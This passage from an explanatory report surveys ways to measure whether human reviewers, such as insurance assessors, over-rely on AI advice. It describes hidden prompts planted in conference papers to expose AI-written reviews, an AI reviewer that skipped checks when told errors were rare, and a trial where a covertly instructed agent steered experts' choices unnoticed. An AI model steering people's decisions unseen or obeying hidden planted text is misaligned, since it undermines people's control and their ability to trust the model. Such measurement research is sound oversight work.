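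None of these measures shows why she switched. She may have deferred to the AI, or she may have gone back to the file and found an exclusion she had missed. The insurer could log whether she reopened the file before switching. This would help tell the two apart, though she might reopen it and learn nothing.

### Faults in current practice

Researchers have not agreed on what to count as *over-reliance*, a common measure in this field. The definitions in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* give three different figures for the assessor in the table. She ended up agreeing with 20 of the AI's 50 wrong recommendations, or 40%. She had first answered 45 of those 50 claims correctly, and she switched to the AI's wrong answer on 15 of them, or 33%. The formula in the review's appendix divides those 15 by all 140 disagreements, which gives 11%. The 40% figure includes five claims that she got wrong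 before she saw any advice, so the AI did not cause those errors.

Campagner and colleagues object that several popular measures of reliance use only the final answer and so measure just agreement. They also criticise Schemmer and colleagues' two measures for using so few cases. In the table, relative self-reliance depends on 45 of the 1,000 claims, so the true value behind the 67% could easily be anywhere from 53% to 80%. With 200 claims, there would be about nine such cases, too few to judge a reviewer.

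Their alternative is a single score for appropriate reliance. It counts the cases in which a clinician corrected a wrong first answer or kept a right one against wrong advice. If she and the AI agreed from the start, the case counts only if her confidence rose when both were right or fell when both were wrong. The scores ranged from 0.28 for the MRI study to 0.52 for one on heart tracings. Using confidence is a good idea, because advice can influence someone without changing her answer. But a radiologist who is right and already certain cannot become more confident, so she gets no credit for the case when the AI agrees with her.

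In 20 of the 22 experiments in the review, the participants were novices, mostly online crowd workers. Seven experiments used a simulated AI, and most of the 22 measured people in a single session. According to the review, researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time, which is what an employer most needs to know about someone who will use the same system for years.

### Sensitivity and readiness to object

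An assessor who becomes warier of the AI will keep more of her right answers, but also more of her wrong ones. Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people tell a signal from noise, separates her wariness from her skill. *Sensitivity* is how well she can tell the AI's wrong answers from its right ones. The *criterion* is how much it takes to make her object at all. With z as the function that turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1),

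sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Someone who objects to right and wrong answers equally often has a sensitivity of zero. A high criterion means that she seldom objects.

Suppose the insurer sends the selective assessor on a course about the AI's most embarrassing mistakes, and afterwards she catches 80% of its errors instead of 60%. She may have learned to recognise the errors, or she may just have become more suspicious. If the AI is still right on 95% of claims, the two possibilities look like this:

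| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Criterion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 60% | 2.0% | 2.31 | 0.90 | 96.1% |
| After, more suspicious | 80% | 7.1% | 2.31 | 0.31 | 92.2% |
| After, more skilled | 80% | 2.0% | 2.90 | 0.61 | 97.1% |

If the course has only made her suspicious, she corrects 10 more errors in every 1,000 claims but makes about 49 more correct answers wrong. That could still be worthwhile if a missed error costs the insurer or the claimant more than about five times as much as a false alarm. But her judgement hasn't improved, and an insurer that tested her only on claims the AI had got wrong could not tell whether she had become more discerning or just more suspicious.

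The formulas assume that the AI's right and wrong answers vary equally in how suspicious they look to the reviewer. If they don't, a change in wariness alone can shift the sensitivity figure a little. Catch rates of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite z value, which is a problem with small samples.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right. These averages imply a sensitivity of only about 0.43. People mostly stuck with what they already thought and weren't very good at spotting which advice to reject.

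This is compatible with the evidence that people defer too much, because a person can reject most of the advice she disagrees with and still accept wrong advice that leaves her worse off. The tendency to reject advice also varied widely across datasets, and on book reviews people showed almost no bias either way, so an employer would have to measure how stubborn its own reviewers are.

### Following the AI more is not the same as deciding better

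Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show that a change in accuracy can conceal how people's reliance on AI has changed. They imagine an AI that is right on 70% of cases and people who accept half of its answers at random, which makes them right 50% of the time. One explanation leads people to accept only 30% of the AI's answers, all of them correct. Another leads them to accept 90% and wrongly reject the other 10%. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases, although the first explanation helped people choose better and the second mainly made them agree more. Either group would have been right 70% of the time by accepting every answer.

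Schoeffer and colleagues distinguish such cases by scoring the quality of a person's reliance from 0 to 1, according to where her accuracy falls between the lowest and highest possible given how often she accepts the AI's advice. The first explanation scores 1 and the second scores 0.

Their framework also gives the insurer a quick check. On yes-or-no claims, an assessor who overrides the AI more than twice as often as it errs will make the decisions less accurate, even if she corrects every one of its errors. If the AI is wrong on 5% of claims, the limit is 10%. The assessor who decided every claim independently overrode 14%, so the insurer could have known from that figure alone that she was less accurate than the AI.

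*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adds a benchmark for how much anyone could have gained. The baseline is the accuracy of the person or the AI alone, whichever is higher. The benchmark is the accuracy of a rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and picks the answer more likely to be right. The paper divides a real person's shortfall from this benchmark into *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it on the wrong cases.

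For the assessor in the table of 1,000 claims, the baseline is the AI's accuracy of 95%. Picking the right answer in all 140 disagreements would have given her 99.5%. She reached 96.1%, a gain of 1.1 points out of a possible 4.5. She sided with the AI in 91 disagreements, close to the 95 in which it was right. If she had chosen those 91 perfectly, she would have reached 99.1%. Only 0.4 points of her shortfall are therefore reliance loss and the other 3.0 are discrimination loss, so telling her to trust the AI more often, or less often, would hardly help.

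The 99.5% benchmark is too high, because nobody could get every disputed claim right from the file. Guo and colleagues face the same problem with real data and also calculate a more cautious benchmark by grouping similar cases and finding which answer was usually better in each group.

They found much the same pattern in an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law-school entrance test with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than they should have, but this hurt their performance much less than following it on the wrong questions did. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the rational decision-maker barely improved on it. An employer should calculate how much a rational decision-maker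 could improve on the AI before blaming its reviewers for adding nothing.

Campagner and colleagues object that Guo and colleagues' definition of appropriate reliance leaves out the rejection of wrong advice. This is a reasonable objection to the rate of following the AI when that rate is used alone. But the calculation of losses does account for whether people reject wrong advice, because accepting it lowers their score. Both approaches need an answer key, unlike the randomised experiments in a later section.

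### Does asking for a first answer change the behaviour?

In most offices, the recommendation is already on the screen when the assessor opens the file. Schoeffer and colleagues give this as one reason for studying people who see the advice from the start. They also warn that a person may anchor on her first guess. An assessor who has typed "refuse" may feel she has to defend that answer. Or she may have read the file more carefully than usual because she couldn't rely on the AI. In either case, the insurer would be measuring behaviour that its own test had produced.

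*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) provides the best-known early evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance. In the experiment, 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. Some participants had no AI. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestions and explanations immediately, and one version of this design included a warning when the AI was uncertain. The rest used one of three designs meant to make them think: answering before they saw the suggestion and then having the option to revise, waiting 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicking a button to see it.

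Taken together, the three designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions on meals where they would have done better alone. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the benefit was greater for people who like effortful thinking. The main comparison pools all three designs, so it is only indirect evidence about the effect of deciding before seeing the advice.

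Other results are less encouraging. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, also from 2021, lay people predicted whether offenders would be rearrested. Accuracy did not clearly differ between those who made a prediction before seeing an algorithm's and those who saw it from the start. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people who decided first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss, meaning they followed the algorithm at closer to the right rate but were no better at choosing when to follow it. Deciding first also did not help in a 2026 trial on heart sounds, described in the next section. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* counts designs that force people to think as a method that works, but it cites the study by Buçinca and colleagues for this, not a replication.

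The objection is therefore at least partly right. Giving a first answer can change how readily people follow the AI, so an assessor may look more independent in the test than she is in her ordinary work. It is less clear that giving a first answer changes her ability to tell good advice from bad. The insurer could check by asking for a first answer on a random half of her claims. If her correction and false-alarm rates are similar on both halves, the test has probably not changed her behaviour much.

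It could also separate the two answers by a few weeks. In one dataset that Berger and colleagues used, 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips without the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, diagnosed the same clips with it. After that gap, an assessor is unlikely to remember or defend her earlier answer to a routine claim. But people also change their minds without advice, so she would need to judge some claims twice without the AI to show how often that happens.

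Researchers can do without first answers by comparing assessors who see the AI's advice with assessors who don't. Suppose 40% of unaided assessors disagree with the AI on a claim, but only 30% of those who see its advice do. The advice has then changed the answers of about a quarter of the people who would have disagreed. Berger and colleagues used this method for the datasets that had no first answers. It can measure deference across a department but cannot identify which assessors deferred. Tejeda and colleagues (2022) built a statistical model that estimates how people use advice without requiring their first answers, and tested it on a task of classifying everyday images.

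Berger and colleagues propose a scheme in which a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person settles any disagreement. On their ten datasets, this was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall than giving people the AI's advice. An insurer that worked this way would routinely collect independent first answers, but it would need a second assessor on perhaps a fifth to a half of claims. When the AI was wrong, which is when oversight matters most, the scheme was about 12 percentage points less accurate than people who had received the AI's advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI.

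### When the first answer already follows the AI

All of these before-and-after measures depend on the first answer being the reviewer's own. A reviewer who has used the same system for a year may have learned what it usually recommends and begun to give that answer before seeing its advice.

Von Felten and colleagues noticed a version of this when they asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with advice from two versions of an AI. One version was trained on data with too many dengue cases. After registering their study plan, the researchers realized that repeated use of the AI could also influence the answers people gave before seeing its advice. They added the order of the cases to their analysis to separate giving in to one piece of advice from gradually adopting the AI's bias. The study was small and used lay people, but an assessor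 has far longer to adopt a system's biases.

The standard measures could even improve as this happened. In the table of 1,000 claims, the assessor's first answer was right on 45 of the 50 claims that the AI got wrong, and she kept 30 of those answers. Suppose that a year later she makes many of the AI's mistakes herself, so her first answer is right on only 15 of 50 such claims, and she keeps 12 of those answers. Her relative self-reliance would have risen from 67% (30 of 45) to 80% (12 of 15), but she would correct 12 of the AI's errors instead of 30. She would also switch less often, because her first answers would differ from the AI's less often.

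To detect this, the insurer has to measure how much the errors in the assessor's first answers overlap with the AI's. It can compare that overlap with the overlap in her answers from before the system arrived, or in the answers of assessors who have never used the system, if the insurer still employs any.

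## Planting known errors in the reviewer's work

An insurer can test whether an assessor catches the AI's errors by planting known errors in her work. It takes claims whose right answers it has already established, changes the AI's recommendation on some of them to a wrong one, and mixes them all into her ordinary queue. The software records her decision on each test claim and stops the result before it reaches a customer. Some of the test claims must keep a correct recommendation, because otherwise an assessor who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

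Software engineers were doing this in the 1970s and called it *fault seeding*. They added known bugs to a program before testing it, then used the share that testers found to estimate how many original bugs were left. If testers find 60 of 100 planted bugs and 30 original ones, those 30 are presumably about 60% of the originals. The program therefore started with about 50 original bugs, and about 20 remain.

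Airports use the idea to test and train security staff. Their software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and afterwards tells the screener that the weapon was artificial. Companies that pay people to label data mix questions with known answers in with the real ones, and stop using workers who get too many of them wrong. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, recommends planted errors to any executive who relies on human review, and describes an untested review step as merely a sign-off.

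### How many errors to plant

Suppose the insurer rechecks 200 ordinary claims instead. If the AI is right on 95% of claims, the sample will contain about ten errors. An assessor who caught six of them has a measured catch rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 83%.

To measure a catch rate c to within plus or minus w, the insurer needs roughly

n = 1.96² × c(1 − c) / w²

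errors. For a catch rate of 60% and a margin of ten percentage points, that is about 92. The insurer would have to recheck about 1,840 claims to find so many natural errors, but it can plant 92 over a year. If the assessor handles 10,000 claims in that time, the share with a wrong recommendation rises only from 5% to 5.9%.

Detecting a decline takes more planted errors. For an 80% chance of noticing that an assessor's catch rate has fallen from 60% to 40%, the insurer needs to plant about 94 errors in each of the two years. For a fall from 60% to 50%, it needs about 385 in each year. The insurer can therefore detect a large drop in one assessor's catch rate, but it will usually need to combine results from many assessors to detect a gradual decline.

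Even a reviewer who catches all of k planted errors could have a true miss rate as high as about 3/k. The arithmetic is the same as in Lijo's rule for AI drafts that pass an audit. After catching 30 out of 30, she may still miss nearly one error in ten.

### Some kinds of error are much easier to catch

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the experiment with 2,784 people that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, used planted errors throughout. Each participant saw ten tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves and modelled the errors on ones that language models had made with similar tables.

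Participants caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of the errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to recognise. On one table, the suggestion was correct, but seeing why took specialist knowledge, and only 21% accepted it.

A reviewer's overall catch rate therefore depends on which errors the tester chooses. With equal numbers of these three kinds, the participants would have caught about 63%. If 10% of the AI's natural errors were wrong digits, 20% came from the wrong cell and 70% broke a rule, the participants would have caught about 45%. An insurer should sort the AI's known errors by kind and plant test errors in the same proportions. Wrong digits are easy to make up, so a hurried tester will probably plant too many of them.

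Beck and colleagues also complicate the finding that people correct less when correcting takes effort. Requiring participants to type in the right figure, rather than only flag an error, discouraged both good and bad corrections. Participants who had to type in the figure raised fewer false alarms and were slightly more accurate, at 68% against 66%. The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for who the participants were and how long they took.

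Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, despite raising more false alarms. This is weak evidence for an insurer to hire sceptics, because four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the score were wrong. Suspicion was therefore justified far more often than it would be with an AI that is right on 95% of claims. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. Neither did the first three suggestions, which were all wrong for half the participants and all right for the rest. Seeing three errors in a row did not make people noticeably warier of the next seven suggestions.

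### Noticing an error and acting on it

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) recorded separately whether reviewers noticed an error and whether they revised their own scores. Twelve reviewers with teaching experience watched 12 teaching videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the reviewers that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had altered its scores.

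The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, which turn the lowest possible score into the highest or the reverse. The 44% comes from 312 judgements of only 26 different errors, so it is less precise than a figure based on 312 different errors would be.

Experts revised their own scores on 21% of the planted errors and 17% of the correct scores. Dong and colleagues conclude that people often recognise a bad output without changing their own rating. In their study this was often the right response, because an expert who distrusted the AI's score could keep her own. For an insurance assessor, however, the AI's recommendation takes effect unless she changes it. If she has doubts but clicks "approve" anyway, so does the error. An insurer could add a "doubtful"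 button to the screen to learn whether she misses errors or notices them and approves them anyway.

### A trial in which the AI stopped working

In the trial on heart sounds, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. Participants first read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers set its recommendations by hand so that its errors increased, with one in the first block, four in the second, five in the third and ten in the last. Half the participants, chosen at random, classified each recording before seeing the recommendation, and the others saw the recommendation first.

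Participants' accuracy fell from about 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI's recommendations in the last block were all wrong, so participants corrected 58% of its errors there. Random guessing would have corrected 50%. Participants who decided before seeing the AI's answer corrected 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw it first.

That gap is weak evidence that deciding first does harm. The effect of the AI's decline differed significantly between the groups over the four blocks, but with 24 people in each group, a comparison of the last block alone would not reach significance. But the trial does undermine the expectation that deciding first protects people against a failing system.

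Participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice gave initial answers that were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so tiredness or harder recordings are unlikely to explain the fall. But their confidence in those initial answers dropped, and did so sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people facing an AI with a reported accuracy of 96% doubted themselves rather than the AI. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said so.

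The researchers describe their participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as a further clue that something was wrong, so they cannot separate the effect of the mismatch from the effect of the wrong advice. Real systems may also fail less abruptly.

An insurer could run a similar drill by planting the same kind of error repeatedly in one week. This would test whether an assessor catches individual mistakes, as scattered errors do, but also whether she realises that the AI has broken and tells somebody. She might correct every claim and still not do that. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers may be better placed than individual doctors to notice such failures, because they can monitor many decisions at once.

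### Planted errors may be easier than real ones

Fault seeding relies on planted errors being as hard to find as natural ones. If testers find 60% of the planted bugs and 30 original ones, the method estimates that there were 50 original bugs and 20 remain. But if the testers found only 30% of the original bugs, there were 100 and 70 remain.

Lijo warns that tests with planted errors can overstate how many errors a reviewer detects, and cites an experiment on AI models that review code. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) gave five models 100 small pieces of code with planted bugs and 50 real code changes from well-known software projects. They scored the models from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines the share of bugs found with the share of the models' reports that were correct. The best model scored 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real changes.

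This comparison exaggerates the difference. The real changes had a median of 117 lines and the planted ones a median of five, so the models had far more to search in the real changes. The real changes were also bug fixes, and a program marked the lines each fix had altered as the bug's location. If the models saw the finished fix, as the task description suggests, a model that correctly found nothing wrong with it would have been scored as missing a bug.

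*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) made a fairer comparison, again with AI reviewers. Twelve models reviewed three versions of each of 42 chip designs: a correct one, one with a bug that a language model had really made, and one with a small planted bug. In 504 reviews of each kind of buggy version, the models missed the real bug 28 times (6%) and the planted bug 9 times (2%). Mahmud's explanation is that a planted bug often changes one visible symbol, while a language model's bug sits inside code that was generated to look right. A plausible but wrong insurance recommendation may likewise be harder to catch than a crude alteration. Neither experiment tested people, so the size of the gap for human reviewers is uncertain.

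Testers can make planted errors more realistic. *BuggyMLE* (2026) rates its planted programming bugs for realism from 1 to 5, where 1 is overt sabotage and the top scores go to bugs that look like honest mistakes. An insurer could rate its errors in the same way and discard the crude ones. Better still, it could reuse errors the AI has made, with the names and dates changed. But this would leave out errors that nobody has noticed, which may be the ones reviewers most need to practise on.

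Some planted errors turn out not to be errors. Dong and colleagues altered 34 scores and had to discard eight, for instance because the experts disagreed about the right score. Mahmud found six designs in which the supposed bug came from a quirk of the testing software, and these had accounted for half of the apparent misses. A second experienced assessor should therefore check every planted error against the file before the insurer uses it.

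Natural errors can also inflate the measured false-alarm rate. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) counts any reported error that does not match a planted one as a false alarm, even if the error is real. If the insurer scored unaltered claims this way, the selective assessor from the earlier examples would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 4.9%, her full override rate, when her true false-alarm rate is 2%. The insurer can avoid this by calculating the rate only from claims whose answers it has verified.

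A test with planted errors should also require the reviewer to explain why she rejected a recommendation. One of Mahmud's AI reviewers flagged 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. It also rejected many of the correct designs, so it probably flagged some of the faulty ones by luck.

### Estimating missed errors from two reviewers

*Capture-recapture* avoids planting anything. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and later see how many of a second catch carry the mark. In a claims office, two assessors review the same claims separately. If the first finds n1 errors, the second finds n2, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

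N = n1 × n2 / m

The formula assumes that the second assessor is no more likely to find an error the first assessor found than any other error. This assumption can easily fail when both assessors use the same AI. Suppose there are 50 errors, and the AI's summaries leave out the facts that would expose 25 of them. Each assessor misses those 25 and finds 80% of the rest.

| What the two assessors read | First finds | Second finds | Both find | Estimate | True number |
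|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both read the full file | 40 | 40 | 32 | 50 | 50 |
| Both read the AI's summary | 20 | 20 | 16 | 25 | 50 |
| One reads the summary, one the full file | 20 | 40 | 16 | 50 | 50 |

When both reviewers rely on the summary, they together find 24 distinct errors, and the estimated total is 25. The insurer would conclude that one error had escaped, when 26 had. The estimate is right again if one reviewer works from the full file without the AI's summary, provided the facts that the summary omits are no harder to find there than the others.

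Reviewers can all miss the same error even without an AI. In the study by Dong and colleagues, one video about cell division placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct before they saw any advice, but the AI flagged the mistake. Adding more reviewers with the same knowledge gap would not have improved the estimate. Planted errors avoid this problem because the tester knows about them whether or not anyone finds them.

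### Rare errors

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people searching through images often miss things that seldom appear. Researchers call this the *prevalence effect*. A reviewer who almost never finds an error may come to need stronger evidence before she objects. The selective assessor catches 60% of errors and wrongly objects to 2% of correct recommendations. If she became more reluctant to object and her false-alarm rate fell to 0.5%, she would catch about 39% of errors, even though her ability to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones had not changed.

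A test with too many errors can therefore make a reviewer look better than she is in her daily work. Errors were far more common in the experiments described above than in the insurer's queue. Half the recommendations in the heart-sound trial were wrong, and Dong and colleagues altered more than a quarter of the scores. People in those studies might have caught an even smaller share of the errors if errors had been rare.

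In Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers, the change was abrupt. The reviewer checked nothing in three out of four cases when told truthfully that 2% of the briefs contained an error, but it checked every figure when told that the rate was 10% or more. Its prompt stated the costs, so the decision was close to a calculation, and people are unlikely to switch so sharply.

Spreading the planted errors thinly helps, but it gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI errs on 1% of claims, 92 planted errors among 10,000 claims nearly double the number of errors the assessor encounters. Planting may also keep her alert, which is useful, but the insurer then knows her catch rate only while the planting continues.

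### Reviewers who recognise the test

An assessor who can tell which claims are tests may check those carefully and approve the others with little checking. Her catch rate on planted errors then rises, but she misses as many real errors as before. An old date or a policy number in an unusual format might reveal a test claim, and colleagues will warn each other about an error they have seen before.

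Test claims with correct recommendations can reveal whether a reviewer has learned to recognise tests. They are prepared in the same way as the claims with planted errors, so they carry the same telltale signs. If she changes their recommendations, or spends longer on them, more often than she does with ordinary claims that were also correct, she has probably learned to spot the tests. The insurer can also compare her results on new planted errors with her results on ones it has used before, and look at real errors that complaints later reveal. Telling staff that tests take place, without saying when, would be fairer, though this may make them more careful.

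### Hidden text at a machine-learning conference

Planted material can also show whether a reviewer did the work herself. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two policies for reviewers of its 2026 submissions, one that banned language models and one that allowed some uses of them. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that a team led by a researcher named Shah put hidden prompts into every submitted paper. A hidden prompt is text that a person doesn't notice on the page but that a language model reads as an instruction. If the prompt tells the model to use an unusual phrase and that phrase appears in a review, a model probably wrote at least part of the review.

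Shah told The Transmitter that the prompts identified hundreds of reviewers who had used AI when they were not supposed to. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) confirms that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because reviewers linked to them had broken rules they had agreed to. One version of the announcement gives the number of these reviewers as 398, and another gives 506.

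The method detects forbidden use of a model but does not measure competence. A reviewer who gave the paper to a model and rewrote the answer in her own words could escape detection, so the true number of violations may be higher than the number detected. A hidden phrase in a review also does not show that the review's judgement was wrong. Atito, a critic quoted in The Transmitter, calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved, and thinks people blame reviewers too much because they are the visible point of failure. According to ICML's *LLM Policy*, the conference also used random assignment to compare outcomes under the two policies. That comparison could reveal more about how language models affect the reviews themselves.

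An insurer could use the technique more narrowly, to check whether an assessor who was asked to settle some claims without AI had done so. Hidden text in the files could reveal that she had pasted them into a chatbot.

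## Randomising what the AI recommends

An insurer can plant an error only where it knows the right answer, and many of an assessor's decisions don't have one. When a burst pipe damages a ten-year-old kitchen, she can allow for repairing the cupboards or for replacing them, and an experienced colleague might reasonably choose the other option. Measures such as relative self-reliance also require a known right answer, so they don't work here either. But the insurer can still measure how much the AI influences her on such claims by randomly choosing which option the AI recommends.

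### How a coin toss isolates the AI's influence

Suppose the AI argues for repair when the coin lands heads and for replacement when it lands tails. Let a be the share of claims on which the assessor chooses repair when the AI favours repair, and b the share on which she chooses repair when the AI favours replacement. Then

flip rate = a − b

The coin flip doesn't depend on the damage, the customer or the assessor's habits, so the two groups of claims differ only by chance. If the AI doesn't influence the assessor, she will choose repair about equally often in both groups, and the flip rate will be close to zero. If the difference is too large to be chance, the AI's recommendation caused it. This test doesn't require knowing whether repair or replacement was right.

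The flip rate also determines how often she follows the AI. On half the claims the AI favours repair, and she follows it on a share a of those. On the other half it favours replacement, and she follows it on a share 1 − b. So

share who follow = ½a + ½(1 − b) = ½ + (flip rate)/2

An assessor whom the AI never influences still agrees with it half the time, so one who agrees with it 86% of the time has a flip rate of 72 points.

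This depends on the coin being fair. Suppose assessors choose repair on 90% of these claims whatever the AI recommends. If the AI always recommends repair, they will appear to follow it 90% of the time, although it influences nobody. If a fair coin decides the recommendation, they will follow it 50% of the time, and the flip rate is zero. The formula also works only when there are exactly two options.

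On some claims, the assessor would choose repair whatever the AI recommended, and on others she would always choose replacement. On the rest, she follows the AI's recommendation or, perhaps occasionally, does the opposite. The flip rate is the share of claims on which she follows the recommendation minus the share on which she does the opposite. If she never does the opposite, a flip rate of 72 points means that the coin determined her choice on 72% of claims. On the other 28% she had a fixed view, which matched the AI's recommendation half the time. Those matches add 14 points, so she agreed with the AI on 86% of claims.

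### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that when experts work with an AI agent, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert still makes the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial, published in October 2026 as *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. They recruited 50 analysts with experience in causal inference, which means estimating from data whether one thing caused another.

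Each analyst used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to study data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative ran a voluntary advisory service for farms, and its board had to decide whether to extend it to every member or close it. According to IT之家’s *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, the board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. It had not said how to measure productivity. The analysts had to make four choices before they could recommend anything, and Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, gives the options:

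| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison | Compare farms' levels of productivity, adjusting for other differences | Compare how productivity changed over time in each group |
| Farms covered | Those enrolled in the service | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count according to production |
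| Recommendation | Extend the service | Close it |

Competent analysts could defend either option in each row. But each of the four choices could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to take it to the other side of the board's threshold.

For each decision by each analyst, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour. The researchers gave the agent this option in hidden instructions, which also told it to argue honestly, not to alter the data, and to change its position if the data clearly supported the other option. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that no participant suspected the agent's position had been set in advance.

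On the four analytical choices, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, a flip rate of 72 points. Among analysts who already favoured an option, 60% switched when the agent disagreed with them, 53 points more than when it agreed. Education, research experience, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect.

The agent's position had a much smaller direct effect on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to make a recommendation when the agent favoured it (p = 0.069). If the agent had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. With 50 analysts making one recommendation each, the trial could reliably detect only large effects on that decision.

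Even so, the analysts may not have kept control of the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's positions on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The 82% is a rough figure because there were at most 50 recommendations to predict. The agent's positions were predictive because the four choices largely determined the estimate, and most analysts then recommended what the estimate implied. Similarly, an assessor might be free to set the final payout, but only after the AI has chosen how to value the kitchen.

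### What the analysts said about their choices

When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on every choice were as confident in their recommendation as the other analysts.

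An older experiment with estate agents found something similar without AI. As The Transmitter recounts, researchers gave agents and students property listings with altered asking prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the asking price influenced their valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their professional judgement.

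The 15% figure is weaker evidence of self-deception than it seems, because the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately and the researchers had asked them to justify their choices, not to say where their ideas came from. If a colleague tells an assessor that damp has probably spread behind the tiles, she will give the damp as her reason and may not mention the colleague. Still, if an insurer reads her written reasons to check whether she thought for herself, those reasons could easily have come from the AI.

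### How far to trust the trial

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Early registration stops researchers from choosing their measures after seeing some results. Such choices would be unlikely to produce a flip rate of 72 points, so the delay matters more for borderline results like the 17 points on the recommendation.

The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. An assessor who has valued kitchens for ten years may be less swayed by the AI's recommendations. The study also used only one task, with artificial data.

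The researchers told the agent to take sides, which employers don't normally do, but an agent without that instruction also leaned consistently in one direction. In a separate check that KIberblick describes, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. An employer would not notice this lean, because there would be no other group of analysts for comparison. IT之家 reports the researchers' warning that many teams using the same model could reach a false consensus.

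The analyses done with AI also had fewer serious flaws in method or code (6% had them, compared with 55% of those done without it) and took less time, with a median of 65 minutes instead of 90. However, the researchers did not form the unassisted group at random. According to 新智元’s *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), another Chinese report, 11 of the 61 recruits chose to work without AI. Those 11 may have been less skilled or less careful to begin with, and 55% of them is only six people.

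Even if the AI did prevent those flaws, the analysts may not have kept their independence. A manager who checked the finished work for mistakes would find fewer, and nothing wrong with the four choices, because both options were acceptable each time. A test with planted errors would not detect the agent's influence for the same reason.

### Persuasion or deference?

Herdagdelen and colleagues write that the agent's positions settled most of the analysis, whether the analysts "were persuaded or went along". The flip rate cannot distinguish persuasion from deference. An analyst who considers a sound argument for difference-in-differences and agrees with it has not deferred, but she still counts towards the 86%.

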